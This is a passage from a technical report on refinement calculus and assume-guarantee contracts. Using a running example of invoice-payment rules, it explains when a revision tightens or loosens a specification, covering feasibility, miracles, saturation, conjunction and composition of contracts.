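| V0 | x:[true, true] | false | false |
| V1 | x:[true, a = 900 ⇒ x ≠ pay] | a = 900 | false |
| V2 | x:[true, a ≥ 400 ⇒ x ≠ pay] | a ≥ 400 | false |
| V3 | x:[true, x ≠ pay] | true | false |
| V4 | x:[true, x = refuse] | true | false |
| V5 | x:[true, x = refuse ∧ a ≠ 900] | true | a = 900 |

V1's postcondition rules out payment when the amount is 900 but allows any answer for the other two amounts, so V1 guarantees non-payment only for 900. The last column, which matters for V5 below, concerns results that satisfy false, which no state does.

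T refines S when wp(S, R) ⇒ wp(T, R) for every R. This means that from any starting state, T guarantees everything S guarantees. The third column shows this for one choice of R, since the condition gets easier to satisfy from V0 to V3 and then stays true. Morgan and colleagues prove that a program satisfies a specification statement exactly when it refines that statement, so one relation again covers both satisfying a specification and tightening it.

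### The two laws

The first law is that strengthening the postcondition is a tightening. Suppose post′ ⇒ post. If every value of x that satisfies post also satisfies R, then so does every value that satisfies post′, because those values also satisfy post. Therefore

pre ∧ (∀x. post ⇒ R) implies pre ∧ (∀x. post′ ⇒ R)

for every R, which is the definition of refinement. All five revisions from V0 to V5 are of this kind.

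The second law is that weakening the precondition is a tightening. If pre ⇒ pre′, then

pre ∧ (∀x. post ⇒ R) implies pre′ ∧ (∀x. post ⇒ R)

for every R. Suppose the company had first tried out its ban on payments with a pilot rule, x:[a ≤ 400, x ≠ pay], which covers only invoices of at most 400. Extending the pilot rule to all amounts gives x:[true, x ≠ pay], which is V3. This is a tightening, because the pilot rule promised nothing about an invoice of 900 and V3 promises that the system won't pay it.

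The second law agrees with the definition of refinement in terms of behaviours. A specification statement restricts only runs that start in a state satisfying its precondition, and permits every other run, including runs that never finish. Weakening the precondition restricts more runs, so the set of permitted runs shrinks or stays the same.

A limit on a permission is easily mistaken for a precondition. The rule "The system may pay if the amount is at most 400" also contains the phrase "at most 400", but extending the rule to all amounts loosens it. The limit belongs in the postcondition, as x:[true, x = pay ⇒ a ≤ 400], which is another way of writing V1. Removing the limit gives V0. When a revision widens a condition, a reviewer therefore has to check whether the condition limits what the system must do or what it may do.

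The two laws combine into an exact test. If the frame stays the same and neither precondition mentions x, then x:[pre′, post′] refines x:[pre, post] exactly when

- pre ⇒ pre′
- pre ∧ post′ ⇒ post

Both checks are necessary because setting R to true in the definition of refinement gives the first, and setting R to post gives the second. They are also sufficient, by the same reasoning used to prove the laws.

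The second check applies only to starting states that the old version covered. For example, the company could replace its pilot rule with W from the previous section, x:[true, a ≤ 400 ⇒ x ≠ pay]. W permits the system to pay an invoice of 900, but the pilot rule permitted this too, because it didn't cover such invoices. W tightens the pilot rule because it requires the system to give an invoice of 900 some answer.

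Morgan and colleagues give an example in which one program refines another because it has fewer choices and covers more starting states. The original program halves a number if it is even and divides it by 3 if it is a multiple of 3. It can do either when both conditions hold, and it fails when neither does. The refined program halves even numbers and divides all others by 3, rounding down. Given 6, the original may produce 3 or 2, while the refined program always produces 3. Given 7, the original has no guaranteed result, while the refined program produces 2.

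Removing a variable from the frame is also a tightening, since it forbids the program to change something it could change before.

### From abort to magic

The loosest specification is *abort*, which we can write as x:[false, post] with any postcondition. No starting state satisfies its precondition, so it places no requirements on the program, and wp(abort, R) is false for every R. Every specification refines it. A program that satisfies abort may change any variable, even one outside the frame, or never finish.

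A specification allows any behavior when the starting state does not satisfy its precondition. The pilot rule's precondition excludes an invoice of 900, so a system that receives one may pay it, ignore it or change the amount. A prohibition that should always hold therefore belongs in the postcondition of a statement whose precondition is true in every starting state.

At the other extreme is *magic*, x:[true, false]. Its weakest precondition is true for every R, because no value of x satisfies false, so the requirement that all such values satisfy R holds vacuously. Magic therefore guarantees both that the system pays the invoice and that it doesn't. It refines every specification, but no program can implement it, because the program would have to finish in a state that satisfies false.

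Refinement arranges specification statements in a *lattice*. This means that any two of them have a strictest specification that both refine and a loosest specification that refines both. For V1 and W, these are V0 and V3. With ⊑ read as "is refined by", the invoice versions form a chain in this lattice:

abort ⊑ V0 ⊑ V1 ⊑ V2 ⊑ V3 ⊑ V4 ⊑ V5 ⊑ magic

Revisions that only tighten can never move down this order, and at the top is a specification that nobody can meet.

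Back and von Wright study a larger lattice, in which specifications are contracts between our agent, whose goals we want to further, and other agents, whose goals don't matter to us. A refinement in this lattice can reduce the other agents' choices, but it can also give our agent new ones. If the company counted its clerk as its own agent, letting the clerk pay invoices of 900 could be a refinement even if the old version forbade it. A tightening-only rule should count nobody as "our" agent, so that a refinement can never permit a new behaviour.

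### Why the calculus admits impossible specifications

Dijkstra ruled out magic by requiring that wp(S, false) = false for every program S, a rule he called the "Law of the Excluded Miracle". No state satisfies false, so no starting state can guarantee that a program will finish in a state that does. Back's original calculus also excluded miracles, but Morgan, Morris and Greg Nelson allowed them in the late 1980s.

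Morgan and colleagues compare miracles to negative numbers, which simplify arithmetic by giving answers to subtractions that are impossible in elementary arithmetic. In one of their examples, a programmer wants to set x to 0 and mistakenly decides that the last step will be x := y. Under the rules of the calculus, the earlier steps must then satisfy x:[true, y = 0]. They have to make y equal to 0 while changing only x, which is impossible unless y is already 0.

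Without miracles, the calculus's rule for working out the earlier steps would need an extra condition to exclude cases like this. Allowing miracles means the rule always gives an answer, and an impossible answer reveals the mistake. A programmer who misses it gets stuck later because he can't turn a miracle into code.

Miracles can also be useful parts of a working program. Suppose a program needs a value that is slow to calculate but easy to check, and the variable y might already contain it. The program can have one instruction that copies y and applies only if y is correct, and another that calculates the value from scratch and applies only if y is wrong. Each instruction is a miracle in the cases it doesn't cover, but a program that includes both as alternatives can always run. Morgan and colleagues also cite Morris and Nelson among those who argue that miracles simplify the theory. For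 instance, enforcing Dijkstra's law complicates the formulas for recursive programs.

These are good reasons for programmers to admit miracles, since they eventually have to produce working code and will discover any that remain. People who revise a rulebook may never face such a test. They could adopt an impossible version and keep revising it, and every revision could pass the refinement check. Since only a miracle can refine a miracle, every revision that passed would also be impossible. A tightening-only rule therefore needs a separate check for impossible specifications.

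### The feasibility condition

Morgan and colleagues call a specification *feasible* if it obeys Dijkstra's law, that is, if wp(S, false) = false. For a specification statement,

wp(x:[pre, post], false) = pre ∧ (∀x. ¬post)

This is false in every starting state exactly when

pre ⇒ ∃x. post

A specification is therefore feasible if every starting state it covers has at least one permitted result. V0 to V4 pass this test because they all allow the system to refuse any invoice. V5 fails because its precondition covers an invoice of 900 and no answer satisfies "x = refuse and 900 ≠ 900". The last column of the table above gives the same result, since wp(V5, false) holds when a = 900.

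Feasibility depends partly on the frame. V5 would be feasible if it let the system change the amount as well as the answer, because the system could change the amount on the invoice from 900 to 100 and then refuse the invoice. Removing the amount from the frame would prevent this, but would make the specification impossible to meet. A reviewer therefore has to repeat the feasibility test even when a revision changes only the frame.

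The company might try to repair V5 by restricting its precondition, which gives x:[a ≠ 900, x = refuse]. This version is feasible but loosens V4, because it lets the system do anything with an invoice of 900, including pay it.

Some notations make this change automatically. In the specification language Z, an author writes a single condition, which corresponds to a specification statement with the implicit precondition ∃x. post. According to Morgan and colleagues, nobody can therefore write a miracle in Z. But if an author adds "never refuse an invoice of 900" to V4, the result is the loosening just described, even though the only new text is a prohibition. Comparing only the written conditions would miss this, but the exact test above would catch it, since V4 covers invoices of 900 and the new version doesn't.

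VDM, another specification method, separates preconditions from postconditions and has a test for miracles, called the implementability test. This seems better for a tightening-only rule because a reviewer can see whether a revision has changed the precondition, and a failed test shows that the postcondition has become impossible to meet.

### Whether a tightening preserves termination

Partial correctness, one of the safety properties mentioned earlier, allows a program to run for ever. A program is *totally correct* if it is partially correct and certain to finish. Dijkstra defined the weakest precondition in terms of total correctness, and contrasted it with Tony Hoare's earlier preconditions, which guarantee only partial correctness.

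The counterpart for partial correctness is the *weakest liberal precondition*, wlp(S, R). It holds in the starting states from which S either finishes in a state satisfying R or doesn't finish. The two are related by

wp(S, R) = wp(S, true) ∧ wlp(S, R)

where wp(S, true) is the condition under which S is certain to terminate.

The choice between wp and wlp greatly affects which programs count as refinements. Suppose a program called loop runs forever from every starting state. Then, for every R, wp(loop, R) is false and wlp(loop, R) is true. If we define refinement with wp, loop is equivalent to abort and refines no specification that guarantees anything. If we define it with wlp, loop refines every specification, as magic does, but unlike magic it is easy to build.

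A tightening-only rule based on partial correctness would therefore let the company replace any invoice system with one that never answers. Total correctness prevents this by requiring the new version to terminate wherever the old one had to, as setting R to true in the definition of refinement shows. V0 permits every answer, but under total correctness x:[true, true] still requires the system to give one, though without a deadline.

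Nelson used a different ordering, which Back and von Wright describe as requiring a refinement to preserve both total and partial correctness. Morgan and colleagues object that it doesn't allow a refinement to reduce the choices open to a program. This makes it unsuitable here, since V1 to V4 remove permitted answers.

### Systems that run for ever

Weakest preconditions depend on a program's final state, so they apply to one invoice round but not directly to a system that answers invoices forever. *Refinement Calculus of Reactive Systems* (Preoteasa and Tripakis, 2014) therefore replaces initial and final states with infinite traces of inputs and outputs. Given a set of acceptable output traces, its *property transformers* return the input traces for which the system must produce an output trace in that set.

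Preoteasa, Dragomir and Tripakis (2017), in *The Refinement Calculus of Reactive Systems*, developed this into a fuller calculus and proved most of its results in the proof assistant Isabelle. Refinement has the same definition as before, with a set of output traces in place of R. Suppose a component accepts the input traces in a set p and relates each of them to a set of permitted output traces by a relation r. A new version with p′ and r′ refines it exactly when

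- p ⊆ p′
- for every input trace in p, r′ permits only output traces that r permits

These are the two checks for specification statements, applied to whole traces. Because the traces are infinite, r can include liveness properties, and refinement preserves them. For example, if the old version guaranteed that it would pay infinitely many invoices as long as no invoice of 900 ever arrived, keeping the guarantee but dropping the condition would be a tightening.

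The calculus also covers components that reject some inputs, and tightening one of these can remove a useful warning. Preoteasa and colleagues describe two components that calculate square roots. The first rejects negative numbers, while the second accepts them but may then output any number. The second refines the first because it accepts more inputs and gives the same results for inputs both accept. Connecting the first to a component that outputs −1 produces an error that a tool can detect before anything runs. Replacing the first with the second removes that error, because the second accepts −1 and outputs an arbitrary number.

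*Towards Compositional Feedback in Non-Deterministic and Non-Input-Receptive Systems* (2015) calls its counterparts of abort and magic Fail and Magic. To exclude miracles, Preoteasa and colleagues define a narrower class of components that reject every input trace for which there is no permitted output. This is Z's implicit precondition again. With the invoice rules in this form, V5 rejects every input trace that contains an invoice of 900. V4 accepts those traces, so V5 fails the first check and counts as a loosening.

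## Stating the rule when the specification rests on assumptions

Many specifications guarantee something only under certain conditions. A payment system may be guaranteed to follow its rules only while the ledger, the database that holds the company's accounts, is up. Engineers often write such a specification as an *assume-guarantee contract*, which separates assumptions about the environment from guarantees about the system's behavior. A revision can change either part, but under the tightening-only rule it may only strengthen guarantees and only weaken assumptions.

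Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2018), in *Contracts for System Design*, trace the idea to the preconditions and postconditions of the previous section. Unlike a precondition, an assumption can restrict what the environment does throughout a run. They focus mainly on companies, such as car makers, that build systems from other companies' parts. They report that customers and suppliers often have to redo work because nobody fully described the conditions in which a part would be used.

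### Environments and implementations

A contract C = (A, G) is a pair of sets of behaviours, the assumption A and the guarantee G. A component is also a set of behaviours, and M ∩ E contains the behaviours that can occur when components M and E run together. Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli (2023), in *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, define two ways in which a component can relate to a contract:

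- E is an *environment* for C if E ⊆ A.
- M is an *implementation* of C if M ∩ E ⊆ G for every environment E.

In the invoice example, suppose the record of each round also shows whether the ledger is up or down. Three amounts, two ledger states and three answers make 18 cases. The company starts with the rule "Assuming the ledger is up, never pay an invoice of 900." Its assumption contains the 9 cases in which the ledger is up, and its guarantee contains the 16 cases that are not payments of 900.

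Suppose a system pays every invoice of 100 or 400. It asks a human about an invoice of 900 when the ledger is up, but pays it when the ledger is down. This system implements the contract because no environment of the contract includes an outage. That might surprise a manager who remembered only the words "never pay an invoice of 900".

### Saturation

To test M against every environment, it is enough to test it against the largest one, which is A itself. M therefore implements the contract exactly when M ∩ A ⊆ G. Writing ¬A for the behaviours outside A, we can restate this as

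M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A

The right-hand side is the set of behaviours the contract permits. Replacing G with G ∪ ¬A is called *saturation*. It makes explicit that the system may do anything once the assumption fails, without changing the contract's environments or implementations. Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin (2021), in *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts*, used the proof assistant Coq to check that the same states satisfy a contract before and after saturation. Once saturated, the company's rule permits 17 cases: the 16 in its written guarantee, plus paying 900 while the ledger is down.

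A reviewer who compares unsaturated guarantees can see a loosening where there is none or miss a real change. For example, under the assumption that the ledger is up, the guarantees "never pay 900" and "never pay 900 while the ledger is up" have the same implementations, but as written the first contains 16 cases and the second 17. Replacing the first with the second would look like a loosening, although it changes nothing. The reviewer can miss a real change when a revision alters the assumption but keeps the guarantee's wording. Saturating both versions before comparing them avoids both mistakes.

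### What a tightening may change

Let (A, G) be the old contract and (A′, G′) the new one, both saturated. The new contract refines the old one when

- A′ ⊇ A
- G′ ⊆ G

The new version then accepts every environment the old one accepted, and every system that implements the new version also implements the old one. Incer and colleagues think of a refinement as a specification that is harder to meet. Accepting more environments counts as stricter in this sense because a system that has to work in more environments has a harder job.

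The table compares the company's rule with two possible revisions. All three versions contain the words "never pay an invoice of 900".

| Version | Assumption | Cases the assumption covers | Cases permitted after saturation | Compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | the ledger is up | 9 | 17 | |
| Assumption dropped | none | 18 | 16 | tightening |
| Assumption added | the ledger is up and amounts are at most 400 | 6 | 18 | loosening |

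Dropping the assumption extends the ban to outages, so the system that pays 900 when the ledger is down no longer implements the specification. Adding the assumption about amounts removes the ban, because it excludes the only invoices the ban applied to. A system that pays every invoice of 900 therefore implements the third version.

Engineers might propose the third version out of caution, perhaps because they have tested the system only on amounts up to 400 and want the specification to reflect that. But an assumption doesn't stop larger invoices from arriving, and it releases the system from its obligations when they do. The engineers can express the same caution as a guarantee by adding the requirement "If the amount is above 400, ask a human", with no assumption attached. The result permits 14 cases, all of which the original permitted, so it is a tightening.

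The same problem arises when a revision turns a duty of the system into an assumption. If "The system logs every payment" becomes "Assuming that every payment is logged", the new text still mentions logging but no longer requires the system to do it. A reviewer should therefore check both whether each sentence is still there and which side of the contract it is on.

Assumptions are often there for good reasons, and dropping one can rule out useful behavior. Consider the rule "Assuming the ledger is up, record every payment in it immediately." Without the assumption, the system can't pay anyone during an outage, because it can't record the payment. Dropping the assumption is still a tightening, but the company should know that it is giving up payments during outages.

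A reviewer can also compare contracts as written, without saturating them first, by using a test with saturation built in:

- A ⊆ A′
- A ∩ G′ ⊆ G

These are the same two checks as for specification statements, with the assumption replacing the precondition and the guarantee replacing the postcondition. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a software tool for calculating with contracts, gives an equivalent test.

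The check on assumptions also catches revisions that narrow the environments a contract accepts without permitting any new behaviour. Suppose the old version is "Never pay an invoice of 900", with no assumption, and the new version adds the assumption that every invoice is for 900. Both permit the same 16 cases, so comparing permitted behaviours reveals no loosening. But the new contract no longer accepts an environment that sends invoices of 100. A department that sends such invoices would now be misusing the system, although it had changed nothing, and any guarantee later added under the same assumption would not protect it. So it seems wise for a tightening-only rule to require both checks.

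### How long the assumption has to hold

The 18 cases describe a single round, but a contract usually governs a whole run, so its author has to decide what happens when the assumption holds in some rounds and fails in others.

Suppose A contains only the runs in which the ledger is up in every round. A single outage then lifts the ban for the entire run, including the rounds before the outage. If we apply the assumption to each round separately, an outage lifts the ban only in the rounds when the ledger is down. There are 18² = 324 possible two-round traces. Applying the assumption to both rounds together forbids only the 17 traces in which the ledger stays up and the system pays 900 at least once, so it permits 307. Applying it to each round separately permits 17² = 289.

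The difference matters more for endless runs. If the system pays an invoice of 900 today while the ledger is up, it has not yet broken the contract, because the ledger might go down next year. Any finite trace can be continued with an outage, so an auditor, who sees only finite traces, could never show a breach. By Alpern and Schneider's definitions, saturation has turned a ban on large payments into a liveness property.

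The company can avoid this by writing "In every round in which the ledger is up, never pay 900" as a guarantee with no assumption. This guarantee is a safety property, and it tightens the contract that assumed an endless run without outages, so the tightening-only rule allows the repair.

### Two requirements on one component

One component often has to meet several contracts. A team may write one about what the component does and another about its timing, each with its own assumption. The *conjunction* of two contracts is the loosest contract that refines both. For saturated contracts, Incer and colleagues give it as

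C1 ∧ C2 = (A1 ∪ A2, G1 ∩ G2)

This follows from the definition of refinement. Any contract that refines both must accept every environment that either one accepts, so its assumption must contain A1 ∪ A2. Its guarantee must lie inside both G1 and G2, that is, inside G1 ∩ G2.

Suppose the company keeps its original rule and adds a second one, "Assuming the ledger is down, ask a human." Once saturated, the first rule permits 17 cases and the second permits 12. Their conjunction has no assumption, because the ledger is always either up or down. It permits 11 cases, made up of eight of the nine with the ledger up and the three with the ledger down in which the system asks a human.

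Applying the formula without saturating first gives a different result. Only 6 cases satisfy both written guarantees, "never pay 900" and "ask a human". The system would then have to ask about every invoice, including one for 100 when the ledger is up, which neither rule requires.

The conjunction of two contracts always refines both. Adding a separate contract to a rulebook therefore tightens the rulebook, whatever that contract assumes. The assumption that the ledger is down does not weaken the company's original rule, because it limits only the new requirement. Attaching the same assumption to the original rule would have loosened that rule. An amendment that contains a new assumption should therefore specify which requirements the assumption applies to.

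Conjunction is easy to confuse with *merging*, which combines contracts by intersecting their assumptions, so both guarantees apply only when both assumptions hold. The ledger is never up and down at once, so merging the company's two rules gives a contract that accepts no environment and permits all 18 cases. In *Pacti*, Incer and colleagues recommend conjunction for requirements that need not hold simultaneously and merging for those that must. Conjunction is the safe choice for a tightening-only rule because merging can weaken both of the rules it combines.

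Kastenbaum and colleagues misprint the definition of conjunction, intersecting the assumptions and uniting the guarantees instead of the reverse. The printed formula defines disjunction, the strictest contract that both original contracts refine. Applied to the company's two rules, it would permit everything. Their Coq code contains the correct formula and a machine-checked proof that it gives the loosest contract that refines both. Readers can catch this mistake by checking that the combination of two requirements never permits a case that either one forbids.

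### Consistency and compatibility

Benveniste and colleagues call a contract *consistent* if it has an implementation and *compatible* if it has an environment. We have to exclude the empty set of behaviours, because it would count as an implementation and an environment of every contract, even though nobody can build a component with no behaviours. A saturated contract is then consistent exactly when G is not empty, and compatible exactly when A is not empty.

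In a saturated contract, every behaviour lies in A, in G or in both. If G is empty, A contains every behaviour, so the only inconsistent contract accepts all environments and permits nothing. Similarly, the only incompatible contract accepts no environment and permits everything. These are the strictest and the loosest contracts, corresponding respectively to magic and abort in the refinement calculus.

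Tightening can make a contract inconsistent but never incompatible, because it can only weaken the assumption. Adding assumptions can make a contract incompatible. For instance, one author might assume that the ledger is always up, and a later author might assume that it goes down for maintenance every night. No environment satisfies both assumptions, so the contract requires nothing of the system. A reviewer who inherits a long list of assumptions should check that they can all hold at once.

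Consistency is a weak test, so a later section gives a stronger one. Even V5 is consistent, because it still permits runs in which no invoice of 900 arrives. Compatibility is also weak, because a contract that has an environment can still allow the system to avoid its obligations by making the contract's assumption false, for example by switching off the ledger.

### The same rule in object-oriented programming

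Programmers apply the same rule when they replace one software component with another. In object-oriented programming, a *class* defines a kind of object and the operations, or *methods*, that other programs can call on it. A *subclass* inherits these methods and may replace some of them. A program written for the original class may receive an object of the subclass instead, so each replacement method must meet the original method's specification.

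Barbara Liskov and Jeannette Wing made this requirement precise in *A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping* (1994). Anything that can be proved about objects of the original type should also hold for objects of the subtype, so a replacement method may weaken the original's precondition and strengthen its postcondition, but not the reverse. If the original method accepts invoices of up to 400, a replacement that accepts only invoices of up to 100 breaks programs that rely on the original.

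Liskov and Wing's definition also restricts how objects may change over time, because checking each inherited method separately isn't enough. Suppose a ledger class has no method for deleting entries, and programs rely on entries being permanent. A subclass could add a delete method while leaving every inherited method unchanged. To prevent this, they let a type include constraints on its objects' histories, which every subtype must preserve. The same problem can arise in a rulebook if a revision gives the system a new kind of action that the old rules didn't address.

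Bertrand Meyer, who built his *design by contract* into the programming language Eiffel, compares a replacement method to a subcontractor, who must accept every job the main contractor accepted and deliver at least what the main contractor promised. Eiffel enforces this through its syntax. A programmer who replaces a method can add a precondition only after "require else", and Eiffel joins it to the inherited precondition with "or". A new postcondition follows "ensure then", and Eiffel joins it to the inherited one with "and". The programmer therefore cannot narrow the precondition or drop part of the postcondition.

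A company could design an amendment form on the same principle. It would have one field for adding situations where an existing rule applies and another for adding demands on the system, but none for restricting an existing assumption. Anyone who wanted to restrict one would have to propose it openly as a loosening.

### Changes to the parts of a larger system

Contracts for the parts of a system complicate the rule, because a change can tighten the contract of the whole system while loosening those of its parts. Cimatti, Demasi and Tonetta (2016), in *Tightening a Contract Refinement*, built a tool that searches for such changes. It starts from a system whose parts have contracts that together refine the contract of the whole, then looks for demands it can remove without breaking that refinement.

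The tool's *top-down* form weakens the assumption of the whole and the guarantees of the parts. Its *bottom-up* form strengthens the guarantee of the whole and the assumptions of the parts. Cimatti and colleagues call both "tightening" because both reduce the slack between what the parts provide and what the whole needs. In this report's terminology, both forms tighten the contract of the whole but loosen the contracts of the parts.

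*Tightening the contract refinements of a system architecture* (Cimatti, Demasi and Tonetta, 2017) gives the example of a control system that must brake whenever the speed reaches a threshold. The system has two speed sensors and switches to the other if the one in use fails. Its contract assumes that both sensors work at the start and that at least one works at any later time. But the system always starts with the first sensor, so the second doesn't need to work at the start. The designers can drop the assumption that it does without changing anything else, and the contract then guarantees braking in more situations.

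The tool finds changes of this kind by adding switches to the logical formulas in the contracts. One switch might delete a condition, and another might weaken "less than" to "at most". The tool searches for combinations of switches that remove as much as possible while the parts still refine the whole. The number of switches grows with the length of the formulas, so Cimatti and colleagues capped it at 350 to keep the search manageable. They tried the method on 875 contract refinements, including some from an aircraft wheel-braking system. Only the top-down form shortened the formulas considerably. The search hit the five-minute time limit on 68 of the refinements. The 2017 paper omits the bottom-up form because it had not proved useful in practice.

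A part's contract sometimes supports several of the larger system's guarantees, and weakening it for the sake of one can break another. The 2017 version of the tool can therefore check all the affected guarantees together, which makes each result safe but may leave nothing to simplify.

Both papers also print the definition of refinement between two single contracts with its inclusions reversed, although the rest of their argument uses the usual direction. A tightening-only rule based on the printed definition would approve loosenings and reject tightenings.

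Whoever writes a tightening-only rule has to decide which contracts it covers. If it covers each part's contract separately, it forbids weakening any part's guarantee, even where the whole system doesn't need that guarantee. If it covers only the whole system's contract, engineers can redistribute duties among the parts as long as that contract never gets looser. The second option is more flexible, but every change to a part requires a new check that the parts together still refine the system's contract.

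A similar question is how much one part of a system may assume about another. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka, 2026) studies networks of connected machines, such as water tanks, that a designer divides into groups. Each group gets a saturated contract, which assumes that neighbouring machines behave in certain ways and guarantees that the group's own machines meet their requirements. Stronger assumptions make a group easier to control because they leave fewer neighbouring behaviours to handle. But if the assumptions are too strong, every group can satisfy its contract while the network fails.

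Kanno and colleagues prove that the contracts together guarantee the requirements of the whole network exactly when two conditions hold. First, no group may assume more about a neighbouring machine than that machine's own requirement ensures. Second, the assumptions that a neighbour is physically able to violate may not form a circle. In a circle, two groups could each break their guarantee, and each failure would make the other group's assumption false. Both would still satisfy their contracts, because a saturated contract permits anything once its assumption is false.

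An added assumption can therefore loosen one component's contract without harming the system as a whole. Suppose the company installs a filter that guarantees that only invoices of at most 400 get through, and this guarantee assumes nothing about the payment system. The payment system's contract may then assume amounts of at most 400, and the company still never pays an invoice of 900. This protection now depends on the filter, so a later revision that weakened the filter's guarantee would remove the ban on large payments even if the payment system's contract stayed the same.

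## Reusing proofs when parts are tightened separately

When several teams maintain the parts of one system, rechecking the whole system after every change is slow and sometimes impossible. If each part's specification only tightens, nobody has to repeat the system's safety proof, because refinement *composes*, meaning that tightening any part also tightens the whole.

### Tightening one part

Suppose the company splits its invoice system into a payment part, which chooses the answers, and a logging part, which writes log entries. The record of each round shows the amount, the answer and whether there was a log entry, which gives 18 possible cases. The payment part follows V1, so it never pays an invoice of 900, and the logging part logs every payment in the round it is made. V1 allows 16 of the cases, the logging rule allows 15, and 14 satisfy both.

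Those 14 cases are the specification of the whole system. In general, a system's specification is the intersection of its parts' specifications. Abadi and Lamport (1995) call this "composition is conjunction" in *Conjoining Specifications*. A behaviour records everything that happens in a world containing all the parts, so the system's specification permits it exactly when every part's specification does.

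This works only if each part's specification does not restrict anything outside that part's control. V1 restricts payments but allows any log entries. A specification also has to allow steps in which only other parts act. *Composing Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1993) gives the example of two unrelated programs running side by side. Their joint behaviour mixes steps of both, so it would satisfy neither specification if each allowed only its own program's steps.

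Now let S1 and S2 be the specifications of two parts, and let S1′ refine S1. Then

S1′ ∩ S2 ⊆ S1 ∩ S2

because every behaviour on the left is in S1′, and therefore in S1, and is also in S2. The same argument works for any number of parts, and when several of them tighten at once. If somebody has proved that S1 ∩ S2 ⊆ P, it follows that S1′ ∩ S2 ⊆ P.

For example, the company can prove that over any ten rounds the payments total at most 4,000 and the log lists them all. If the payment team later adopts V2, it only has to check that V2 refines V1. The proof about the whole system then still holds, and the team doesn't need to see the logging rule.

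The saving grows with the number of parts. Ten parts with ten states each can have ten billion combined states, but comparing two versions of one part involves at most 100 pairs of states if the old version is deterministic.

### Merging revisions made at the same time

Two teams can also tighten the same specification independently. Suppose both start from V0. The fraud team forbids paying invoices of 900, which leaves eight pairs, and the support team forbids asking humans, which leaves six. The merged version permits only the five pairs that both revisions permit: pay or refuse for 100 and 400, and refuse for 900.

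Tightenings *commute* because intersection gives the same result in any order and any grouping. Applying a revision twice has no further effect, and merging two revisions gives a version that refines both of them and the original.

Loosenings don't have this advantage. Suppose one person wants to change V1 to permit paying invoices of 900, while another wants to forbid all payment. If the company adds the permission first and the ban second, the result is V3, with six pairs. If it adds the ban first, the permission remains and the result has seven pairs.

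The merge has to combine what the revisions mean, which may differ from combining their texts. If the support team saves its file over the fraud team's, the system can pay invoices of 900 again. The support team's file tightens V0 but loosens V1, the version in force when the team saved it. A company can avoid this by intersecting the revisions or by comparing each revision with the version in force when it takes effect.

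Shared definitions can cause a similar problem. Suppose one author narrows the definition of "trusted supplier" while another adds the rule "Never refuse a trusted supplier". In the merged text, the new rule protects fewer suppliers than its author intended. Replacing the term with its definition in each revision before merging them preserves both authors' meanings.

### Composing contracts

When parts rest on assumptions, one part may ensure what another assumes. The composition of two saturated contracts (A1, G1) and (A2, G2) has

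- guarantee G = G1 ∩ G2
- assumption A = (A1 ∩ A2) ∪ ¬(G1 ∩ G2)

Both parts have to keep their guarantees, so their combined guarantee is G1 ∩ G2. The environment has to satisfy each part's assumption only where the other part's guarantee doesn't already ensure it. In *Contract Theories*, Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2015) derive the combined assumption A as the largest one for which A ∩ G2 ⊆ A1 and A ∩ G1 ⊆ A2.

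For example, the filter from the previous section assumes nothing and guarantees that only invoices of at most 400 get through. Suppose the payment system assumes amounts of at most 400 and guarantees that it never asks a human. Of the nine pairs of amount and answer, the filter's guarantee permits six and the payment system's saturated guarantee permits seven. Both guarantees permit four pairs, which are pay or refuse for 100 or 400. The composed assumption contains all nine pairs, so the combined system assumes nothing about its environment.

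Composition is *monotone*, which means that refining the parts refines the result. If (A1′, G1′) refines (A1, G1) and (A2′, G2′) refines (A2, G2), then

G1′ ∩ G2′ ⊆ G1 ∩ G2

(A1′ ∩ A2′) ∪ ¬(G1′ ∩ G2′) ⊇ (A1 ∩ A2) ∪ ¬(G1 ∩ G2)

The first line holds because each guarantee has shrunk or stayed the same. The second holds because each assumption has grown or stayed the same, and a smaller intersection of guarantees has a larger complement. *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (Delahaye and Caillaud, 2008) states this result and leaves the proof to the reader. It also proves that if each component implements its contract, the components together implement the composition.

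Their paper extends the second result to components that satisfy their contracts only with some probability. If two components satisfy theirs with probabilities of at least β1 and β2, the pair satisfies the composed contract with probability at least β1β2, provided the contracts' random inputs are separate. The guarantee therefore weakens as components are added. Ten components at 99 per cent each give a bound of about 90 per cent.

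The order in which contracts are combined can matter. Suppose a security team and a timing team each write one contract for the payment part and one for the logging part. The company can take the conjunction of each part's two contracts and then compose the results. Alternatively, it can compose the two security contracts, compose the two timing contracts, and take the conjunction of the results. According to Benveniste and colleagues, the first result refines the second. The formulas give the same guarantees either way, but the first result may accept more environments, so switching from the first to the second could loosen the specification.

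Monotone composition lets teams work separately. In *Interface Theories for Component-Based Design*, de Alfaro and Henzinger (2001) require this of any theory of interfaces and call it *independent implementability*. If two interfaces are compatible and each team refines its own, the refined interfaces must also be compatible, and their composition must refine the original composition.

This helps a reviewer only if compatibility carries over from the old versions to the new ones. Henzinger, in *Interface-based Design 2*, contrasts this with a principle for processes, under which compatibility carries over from detailed versions to more abstract ones. A team couldn't use that principle to check whether its tightened part still fits the others. Assume-guarantee contracts meet the requirement because two contracts are compatible when their composed assumption is not empty, and by the second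 line of the proof, tightening can only enlarge this assumption.

### When parts rely on each other

None of these proofs is circular, because each shows that a new part refines its old version without assuming anything about the other parts. But a proof about the original system often has to assume that part 1 works correctly to show that part 2 does, and vice versa. Whether such an argument is valid depends on which properties the parts guarantee.

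*Conjoining Specifications* illustrates this with two small programs. One repeatedly copies d into c, and the other repeatedly copies c into d. Both variables start at 0. The first program keeps c at 0 as long as d is always 0, and the second keeps d at 0 as long as c is always 0. We can correctly conclude that both variables stay at 0. But the first program also guarantees that c eventually equals 1 if d eventually does, and the second guarantees the same with c and d exchanged. By the same reasoning, both variables would eventually equal 1, which is false because neither ever changes.

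The argument about staying at 0 is valid by induction on time. Suppose each part keeps its guarantee for at least one step longer than its assumption holds. If either guarantee ever fails, there is a first step at which one does. Both guarantees held before that step, so both assumptions did too, and neither guarantee can fail at that step, which is a contradiction. Therefore neither guarantee ever fails.

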